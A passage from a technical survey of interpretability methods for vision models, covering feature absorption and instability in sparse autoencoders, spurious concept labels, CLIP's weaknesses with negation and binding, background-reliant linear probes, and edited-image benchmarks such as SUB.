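| Absorption | "Bird" latent | "Penguin" latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (δ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Half (δ = 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| Full (δ = 1) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The sparsity penalty grows with total activation, so training favours full absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves this for two features when one is a special case of the other and the specific one sometimes occurs. A TopK SAE limits how many latents can be active at once, so absorption also allows another latent to be active.

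The "bird" latent responds to every bird except penguins. Tests that use only its top images can't detect this, because those images all show birds. A test needs pictures of many kinds of bird to find the ones that don't activate the latent. This absorption also affects editing. Removing the "bird" latent would leave the penguin's "bird" component intact, because the "penguin" latent supplies it.

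### One object in pieces

In vision models, a concept can also be split between latents across an image. Most SAEs for vision transformers process each image patch separately, so a lawn may activate one latent in some patches and a different one in neighbouring patches. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that shuffling the patches would not change the loss. The loss therefore does not favour a latent that covers the lawn over one that covers scattered pieces of it.

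Their Spatial-SAE divides each patch's activations into a smooth part s, which neighbouring patches should share, and a local part for edges and small objects. Besides the usual terms, the loss includes a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_{(i,j)}w_{ij}\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert^2$$

over pairs of neighbouring patches, where w is the weight of a pair. If a "grass" latent has smooth activations of 1, 0, 1, 1 in a row of four patches and all weights are 1, the penalty is 2. Filling the hole reduces it to 0. A separate term encourages the local parts of neighbouring patches to differ.

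On artificial data with known concepts, the method recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2 features, Mencattini and colleagues looked for the latent that best detected each annotated class of object or surface, and compared its F1 score with a linear probe's. With TopK, the latents reached 65.4% of the probe's score, up from 57.5% for an ordinary SAE. Reconstruction worsened, mainly for fine spatial detail.

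A language model also rated the new latents as more consistent in meaning, but no people evaluated them. The smoother maps may mislead, because the smooth part of a patch comes entirely from its neighbours. A "grass" latent could be active on a patch that shows only a ball on the lawn.

### Different runs, different latents

Two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different latents, which suggests that latents are not simply the model's own concepts. Researchers test for this difference by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and sometimes also the order of the training data.

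Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, pair each latent of one SAE with a different latent of the other so that the directions agree as well as possible, and take the average cosine similarity:

$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\bigl(d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)}\bigr)$$

where π is the pairing. On DINOv2, a TopK SAE had a stability of only 0.54. Fel and colleagues read values around 0.5 as a first sign that half the concepts stay the same and half are new. But the average could also come from latents that have all shifted somewhat. In the hue example, one run might place its latents at red, green and blue and another at yellow, cyan and magenta. Every matched pair would be 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, yet both SAEs would rebuild the same circle.

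Their archetypal SAE requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. In practice, it averages 32,000 cluster centres, and a relaxed version lets each direction deviate slightly from its average. These are the results on DINOv2:

| Method | Variation reconstructed | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 55.5% | 0.93 |
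| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The archetypal SAE seemed to combine the stability of older methods with the reconstruction quality of SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a simpler explanation for the stability. Both training runs in the comparison start from the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries are identical before training begins. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison with the original researchers' demonstration code, on DINOv2 features of rabbit pictures, and measured the average distance (one minus the cosine) between matched directions.

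| SAE | Distance between runs | Variation reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

An ordinary TopK SAE with the same shared start was more stable than the archetypal one. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs on a language model from different random starts. The distance between runs fell from 0.88 to 0.35 during training, but ordinary TopK SAEs reached 0.17. The vision test covers one class and one set of training options, so it doesn't rule out a benefit elsewhere. But it shows that agreement between runs with the same start is weak evidence that the data determine the latents.

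The archetypal constraint may still have other advantages. When Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and looked for one latent per object, the relaxed version detected the objects with 94% accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 81% for TopK. Some of these tests had 20 possible objects, so always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time. The rebuttal did not examine this result.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, studied language models and used a stricter test. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their latents in Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with an SAE of 131,000 latents. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given run appeared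 in none of the others.

Shared latents were easier to explain on average, but many unmatched ones also had clear explanations, so any single run misses some interpretable latents. Overlap between runs fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) argues that unstable directions can help with reconstruction and are not just random artefacts. As its title indicates, a group of latents can span the same space in different runs even when the individual latents differ, as with the two sets of hues.

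### Does removing the matching latent have the same effect?

Two latents can point in the same direction but be active in different parts of a picture. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compares what happens when each is removed. Let δ be the change in the vision model's output after removing a latent, and δ′ the change after removing its match in another SAE. The error is

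$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change. Li trained five SAEs for each of three settings and tested 2,560 pairs in each. A match is "strong" if both the encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.7.

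| Setting | Latents | Active per patch | Strong matches | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches, so the passes are not accidental. Only strong matches passed, though in layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 strong matches failed. The SAEs for that layer had by far the most active latents per patch, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that more active latents mean less overlap. All of these SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, so the percentages may not apply to larger training runs.

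Splitting alone does not seem to explain the instability. If it did, a combination of latents from the second SAE should be able to replace the missing one. Li tested this with a weighted sum over all of the second SAE's latents, but among the pairs without a strong match, at most 11 per setting passed. The hue example suggests that this is because the two SAEs divide the same information into different removable parts. Both sets of latents can rebuild every hue, but removing "red" from a yellow picture in one SAE leaves green, while the other SAE represents yellow with a single latent that can only be kept, weakened or removed.

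Li also wanted to know whether latents that pass would get the same name in both SAEs, but could name too few latents with the available object annotations to tell. Latents with equal effects would probably get similar labels from the same images. For the many latents without a close match, a label may reflect one SAE training run as much as the vision model.

### When redundancy is a fault

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as one useful way of dividing up activation space, in which categories can always be divided further. On this view, splitting is not in itself an error. The difference between a business jet's windows and an airliner's is useful for classifying aircraft families, and merging the two latents would hide a distinction the classifier may use.

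A distinction between two latents is more likely to be real if they respond to different new images in a way people can name, if the same distinction appears in other training runs, and if removing each latent affects the output differently. Two latents that fail all three tests are probably duplicates. Absorption is a different problem, because "penguin" is a real category but the "bird" latent no longer matches its label because it does not respond to penguins. Treating the two latents as a group restores the concept. Klotz and colleagues similarly matched groups of latents to annotated attributes.

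A distinction can also be real in the activations but unimportant for a task. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that the latents most useful for reconstruction need not be the most useful for classification. On CIFAR-100, strengthening all of a picture's active latents raised one CLIP model's accuracy from 64% to 68%. Using the labels of similar pictures to choose which latents to strengthen raised it to 85%. But using the same labels without an SAE gave 84%. Most of that gain therefore came from the labels, and the experiment provides little evidence about which latents matter.

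Redundancy also makes it harder to test whether the model uses a concept. If five latents carry "grass", removing one may barely change the output because the other four remain. A fair test has to remove all five together, including any that a labelling method has named "lawn" or "meadow".

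## Spurious concepts and misleading labels

Suppose an animal classifier has a unit labelled "beach" that raises the score for sea turtles. If the label is correct, the classifier has a flaw, because it recognises turtles partly by the sand around them. But the unit may instead respond to flippers, and be labelled "beach" only because most photographs of turtles show a beach. Such a label is spurious, since it fits the images only because its concept appears alongside what the unit responds to. A researcher who believed the label would try to correct a flaw that the classifier doesn't have.

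### Correct labels that reveal a bias

Bhalla and colleagues used SpLiCE, which writes an image's CLIP vector as a weighted sum of words, to look for biases in CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They decomposed all the images in a class and combined the results. The ten most common concepts for "woman" included "bra" and "swimwear". For "man", the only clothing words in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers then looked through the images and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the class "woman" showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

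They confirmed other findings in similar ways. "Lilac flowers" was a common concept for monarch butterflies in ImageNet, and nearly half of the validation pictures of these butterflies contained purple flowers. In photographs of cars built between 1991 and 2012, the weights of "convertible" and "yellow" generally followed the true share of convertibles and yellow cars in each year.

All this evidence is about collections of images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-100 could use swimwear as a sign of a woman, but Bhalla and colleagues didn't test one. They did test a linear classifier that used the word weights to classify pictures of land and water birds. In the training set, most birds appear on the matching background, and "bamboo" had an average weight of 0.0196 for land birds and 0.0007 for water birds. The classifier recognised only 48% of water birds on land. When the researchers removed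 "bamboo", "hiking", "rainforest" and every entry containing "forest", this rose to 60%, while accuracy for land birds on land fell only from 98% to 97%. The classifier therefore relied on the background, and probably still relied on the remaining background words.

With SpLiCE, a person has to decide that swimwear is irrelevant to being a woman. Choi and Lim object to this, and their method, *ConceptScope*, makes the decision automatically for the latents of its sparse autoencoder (SAE). For each class y and latent c, it blacks out the region where the latent is active, then does the reverse and shows only that region. It calculates a necessity score N and a sufficiency score S over the n images x of the class:

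$$N=\frac{1}{n}\sum_x\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x\text{ without }c)},\qquad S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_x\frac{P(y\mid x\text{ with only }c)}{P(y\mid x)}$$

Here P is CLIP's similarity between the picture and the class name. In a made-up example, a photograph of a turtle on a beach has a similarity of 0.30 with "sea turtle". Blacking out the shell lowers it to 0.20, and the shell alone gives 0.27, so N is 1.5, S is 0.9 and their average is 1.2. Blacking out the beach instead gives 0.29, and the beach alone gives 0.18, so the average is 0.82. *ConceptScope* counts a latent as part of the class itself if its average is well above the norm for the class. It treats the rest as context, and calls a context latent a bias if its mean activation on the class is more than one standard deviation above that of the other context latents.

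The method's weakness is its reliance on CLIP's similarity scores. If CLIP has itself learned to associate turtles with beaches, blacking out the beach will lower the similarity, and the method may treat the beach as part of the turtle.

Choi and Lim first tested the method on datasets with known biases. They took the ten test images that most activated each bias latent and measured the share that showed the right attribute. This share was 100% for the land and water birds and for a dataset of celebrity faces. On the harder NICO++ benchmark it was 73% to 74%, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. They then searched datasets without bias annotations. In ImageNet, about 75% of the pictures of leatherback turtles were taken on beaches and 15% underwater. Necklaces often appeared on mannequins, and bridegrooms often appeared in East Asian settings. In SUN397, a collection of scenes,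 ice rinks were associated with New York City.

The evidence for these new biases is weaker because it consists mainly of example pictures and names written by GPT-4o. A latent named "New York City" might respond to any tall buildings around an outdoor rink, in which case the correlation would be real but the name would be too narrow.

To test whether such biases affect classifiers, Choi and Lim divided ImageNet's test pictures into four groups, according to whether the class's own concepts and its bias concepts were more or less active than average. All 34 models they tested showed roughly the same pattern. Accuracy was highest when both were strong, lower when only the class's own concepts were, lower still when only the bias concepts were, and lowest when both were weak. We would expect this if classifiers rely somewhat on the usual surroundings, but turtles photographed in unusual places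 may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as an odd angle.

### How co-occurrence and missing words mislead

Bouanani and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat", because cats like to sit in cartons. They explain the error with a simple model of a strongly activating image's CLIP vector:

$$\phi(x)\approx\alpha\,c+\beta\,f$$

where c is the direction of what the neuron responds to (carton), f is the direction of what accompanies it (cat), and α and β are their strengths. Many labelling methods average these vectors over the top images. Suppose that α is 0.5 in every image, that nine images in ten contain a cat, and that β is 0.8 in those. The average is then 0.5c + 0.72f, so the closest word is "cat". Adding more pictures of the same kind changes nothing. If the probing images came from a warehouse where only one carton in ten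 held a cat, the average would be 0.5c + 0.08f and the label would be "carton". The same neuron can therefore get a right or a wrong label depending on the probing images.

Comparing a neuron's top images with similar ones that don't activate it helps. FALCON, an early method of this kind, deleted every word that also fitted the weakly activating images. Bouanani and colleagues consider this too crude, because deleting a partly relevant word may make the remaining labels less accurate.

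Even with ideal images, the vocabulary may lack the right word. In the most extreme case Zaigrajew and colleagues found, 44% of LINE's best labels were missing from the starting list of ImageNet class names. Sparse methods can also choose the wrong word when the right ones are available. Bhalla and colleagues noticed that SpLiCE's decompositions consist mostly of nouns, and suspect that nouns replace adjectives because one word, such as "lemon", can express both "yellow" and "fruit". SpLiCE penalises total weight, so it may choose "lemon" even for a picture of another yellow fruit.

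### What CLIP gets wrong about text

Many labelling methods use CLIP to choose the word that fits best, so its errors can become labelling errors. Winoground, a test of language understanding, requires a model to match two pictures with two captions that contain the same words in a different order. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that CLIP-type models do this only slightly better than chance, and that they are also weak at negation, counting and spatial relations.

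*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) examines binding, the ability to connect an attribute with the right object. In earlier research, CLIP often treated a caption as an unordered collection of words. An experiment by Bhalla and colleagues suggests why. They placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and found that the combined image's vector was roughly the average of the two pictures' vectors, with a cosine of about 0.76. If vectors simply added up, a red cube with a blue ball would have the same vector as a blue cube with a red ball. The match is only approximate, so some information about binding may survive. Still, the label "yellow beak" could score well on a bird with a black beak and a yellow breast.

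Further training helps less with attributes than with word order. The method in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) improved CLIP's results by 21.9% on a test of word order and 14.4% on one of relations, but only 5.8% on one of attributes. Attributes matter more for labelling, because phrases like "yellow beak" are much more common in labels than sentences whose meaning depends on word order.

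Negation hardly changes CLIP's text vectors either. Bhalla and colleagues put "not" in front of every word in their vocabulary, and the average cosine similarity between a word and its negation was 0.87, or 0.61 after centring. A label like "not striped" would therefore probably score high on striped pictures. Bhalla and colleagues also concluded that CLIP gives more weight to text in a picture than to objects, because SpLiCE's top words for a photograph that included a sign contained the text on the sign. This is a single example, but it is a reason to be cautious about units whose top images contain logos, captions or watermarks.

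### Words with two meanings

In the supplement to their paper, Sammani and colleagues describe a different kind of error, in which concepts come from the words in a class name rather than from the pictures. Their concept bottleneck uses a text encoder trained without images. For the duck called a drake, the top concepts included "Rihanna", "Robbie" and "lyric", which suit the musician Drake. For the African grey, a parrot, they included "ethiopian" and "tanzania", from "African", and "purple" and "blue", from "grey". "Cock" produced terms for male genitals.

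Sammani and colleagues reply that correct words such as "duck" still appear among the top concepts, and that the wrong associations contribute only about 0.01% of the prediction score. This is more reassuring about the prediction than about the explanation. If all 20,000 words in the vocabulary contributed equally, each would account for 0.005% of the score, so a word can evidently reach the top of the list while contributing almost nothing. "Duck" is on the same list and may not contribute much more. If so, a reader who sees only the top words would learn very little about how the score came about.

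Sammani and colleagues also point out that bottlenecks based on CLIP have the same problem, and that it is much less severe with a concept list written for ImageNet. But their bottleneck on a standard vision transformer was less accurate with lists written by a language model (76.4%) than with the general list (79.3%). They also criticise such lists for introducing spurious correlations.

### Accurate probes that miss their concept

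Most of the methods above start with a unit and look for a word. A linear probe starts with a word, such as "horse", and looks for a direction, so an accurate probe might be expected to have the right label by construction. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested this with 148 kinds of object and a late layer of a ResNet-50.

For each object, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then ran it on more pictures without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly accepted. They trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from ordinary pictures without the object. The second "horse" probe, for example, was therefore never trained on a picture of a horse. Yet the second probes detected their objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The average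 cosine between the directions of an object's two probes was 0.62. For comparison, the cosine between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together, was 0.44.

A layer has far more activations than there were training pictures, so many directions separate the 100 pictures perfectly. Nothing in the training favors a direction that corresponds to the horse over one that corresponds to a pasture. Some of the false positives may also have resembled the object itself, as a cow resembles a horse, so backgrounds may not account for all of the 74%.

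A second experiment tested the role of backgrounds more directly by replacing them with random pictures that didn't contain the object. The researchers also measured how much of the evidence for the object came from inside its outline. The table gives percentages for several kinds of probe.

| Probe | Original pictures | New backgrounds | Evidence inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9 | 55.1 | 16.1 |
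| Difference between average activations | 80.4 | 53.5 | 14.3 |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
| Trained on outlines, same weights at every position | 72.8 | 60.7 | 22.5 |

The ordinary probes' accuracy fell almost to chance. Some of that drop may have occurred because the cut-and-paste pictures look unnatural and because objects could fill as little as 1% of the original picture. Probes trained on outlines lost much less accuracy but were still right only about 60% of the time.

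Pictures of what the probes responded to support the same conclusion. The ordinary "car" probe reacted to roads and vegetation. The "building" probe often relied on an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. But the probes had learned something about their concepts. Moving a picture's activations along the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes.

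### Where a unit is active and what activates it

Several labelling methods crop an image to the region where a unit is active, and *ConceptScope* blacks out everything outside that region before GPT-4o names a latent. Both approaches work only if a patch's activations mainly represent what is in that patch. In a vision transformer, attention passes information between all the patches, so the activations at a bird's beak may also contain information about its legs.

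*Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect. (Metonymy is referring to a thing by the name of something closely connected with it.) The researchers divided images of birds and faces into parts and obtained a vector for each part in two ways. In late masking, the model processes the whole image, and the researchers then average the activations within the part. In early masking, attention cannot cross the borders between parts, so the vector for the head depends only on the head. A linear classifier then predicts attributes like beak shape from each vector. Part specificity is the classifier's average precision with the correct part's vector minus its average precision with the other parts' vectors.

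| Model | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With late masking, the wrong part predicted an attribute almost as well as the right one. This could be because the attributes go together in nature, since the colour of a bird's head is a good guide to the colour of its wings. Early masking controls for this, because it stops information passing between parts but leaves those natural correlations in place. Aniraj and colleagues summarise the difference in specificity as about threefold for birds and tenfold for faces, but it varies widely between models. For MAE, a model trained to fill in missing patches, specificity on birds rose by only a fifth.

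One test on chest X-rays measured how often the region that best predicted a finding overlapped the area radiologists had outlined. For a model specialised in X-rays, the two overlapped in 53% of cases with late masking and 62% with early masking. A two-stage model that first finds the parts and then processes each one reached 76%, but used roughly twice as much computation.

These results show that information about one part is available at another, but not that any particular unit responds to it. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied individual latents of SAEs trained on the layers of a CLIP model. Their method works backwards through the network from a latent's activation in one patch and estimates how much each input patch contributed to it.

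In one picture, a latent that Han and colleagues call "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but spilled pills elsewhere contributed most to its activation. They report that it responds only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. A labelling method that cropped the picture around the point of highest activation would have described the floor. Another latent seemed to respond to open mouths, but only when the eyes and nose of a roaring face were also present.

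To test their estimates, Han and colleagues started from a blank picture and added patches of the original, most important first. The latents' activation returned faster when they ranked patches by estimated contribution than when they ranked them by activation. They also examined the first 100 latents in each layer by hand. Latents that were active away from their cause were rare before layer 9 and made up about 14% at layer 22. The judgement is subjective, but on these figures the place where a latent activates is a fair guide to its cause for most latents, even in late layers.

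### Attributes inferred from the species

Bird classifiers are a good test of spurious labels because birds of the same species nearly always have the same attributes. A unit labelled "blue crown" (the crown is the top of the head) may respond to blue crowns or to anything that identifies a blue jay, and it is hard to tell which from ordinary photographs. For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) therefore created 38,400 pictures of birds with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

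Image generators have trouble producing such combinations, and a plain request for a blue jay with a yellow crown produced an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues instead generated two pictures in parallel, one of a blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. The two pictures shared most of their content at first, and less as the details emerged. A multimodal model selected the best 50 of the 500 pictures for each combination, and people then checked samples and removed unreliable attributes and combinations. The final set covers 33 species and 32 attributes.

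They tested concept bottleneck models (CBMs) trained with human annotations. The table shows how often (in per cent) each model detected the new attribute and how often it correctly classified the old one as absent. The last column gives accuracy on the same attributes in real photographs.

| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute reported absent | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 40.8 | 51.6 | 95.9 |
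| Separate network for each concept | 0.4 | 100.0 | 78.3 |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 77.9 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 79.4 |

The standard CBM seems to do better than people on real photographs. This is possible because its training and test labels list the typical attributes of the species, regardless of what the individual picture shows. A model that recognises the species and looks up its attributes would get a perfect score. That strategy fails when an attribute is replaced, and the CBM still reported the old attribute about half the time.

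Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than the 50% expected from guessing. Averaging the two columns gives a fairer comparison, because a model that always answers "absent" would score 0% in the first and 100% in the second, and the model with separate networks comes very close to that. The standard CBM averages 46%, the separate networks 50%, and people 95%. The concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, averages 66%. Training the standard CBM on the annotations of each individual picture raised its average only to 53%.

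CLIP and similar models had to choose one attribute from a group, such as the possible crown colours, or "none". They picked the new attribute in 39% to 47% of cases, compared with 9% expected by chance and 92% for people. They picked the removed attribute in 18% to 27% of cases, two to three times as often as chance. Bader and colleagues see these errors as a sign that the models infer attributes from the species. Failing to match colours to body parts could produce the same errors, since a blue jay with a yellow crown still has blue elsewhere. Replacing colours that appear nowhere else on the bird would help distinguish the two explanations.

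### New images, edited images and changes to the model

The simplest way to check a doubtful label is to collect new images. For the neuron labelled "cat", pictures of empty cartons and of cats without cartons would reveal the mistake. But new images often repeat the old correlations. A search for "yellow beak" returns birds that also have the other features that usually accompany a yellow beak, and no search will find many blue jays with yellow crowns.

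Edited images, such as those in *SUB* and the attribute edits by Klotz and colleagues described earlier, can break such correlations. Zaigrajew and colleagues use an image generator to remove the labelled concept from a picture and measure how far the neuron's activation falls. A large fall is good evidence for the label if nothing else has changed, but that is hard to guarantee. For example, removing a cat from a carton also changes the visible part of the carton. Edits also test only the alternatives somebody has thought of, whereas tracing an activation back to its causes can reveal an unexpected one, such as the spilled pills.

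Neither kind of image shows whether a classifier uses the unit. Testing this requires changing the model. In their supplement, Sammani and colleagues built a bottleneck to distinguish land birds from water birds and tested it on 140 pictures. With one of the underlying classifiers, setting all bird concepts to zero lowered accuracy from 54% to 41%, while reducing all other concepts to a tenth of their strength raised it to 59%. The bottleneck therefore depends on both groups of concepts, but with only two classes, 59% is not much better than guessing.

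Intervening on a unit also does not test whether its label is correct. If switching off the "beach" unit lowers the score for sea turtles, the classifier uses whatever the unit responds to, which could be flippers. To show that the classifier relies on beaches, a researcher would have to remove the beach from the pictures and find that the unit's activation falls, then restore that activation inside the model and find that the turtle score recovers.
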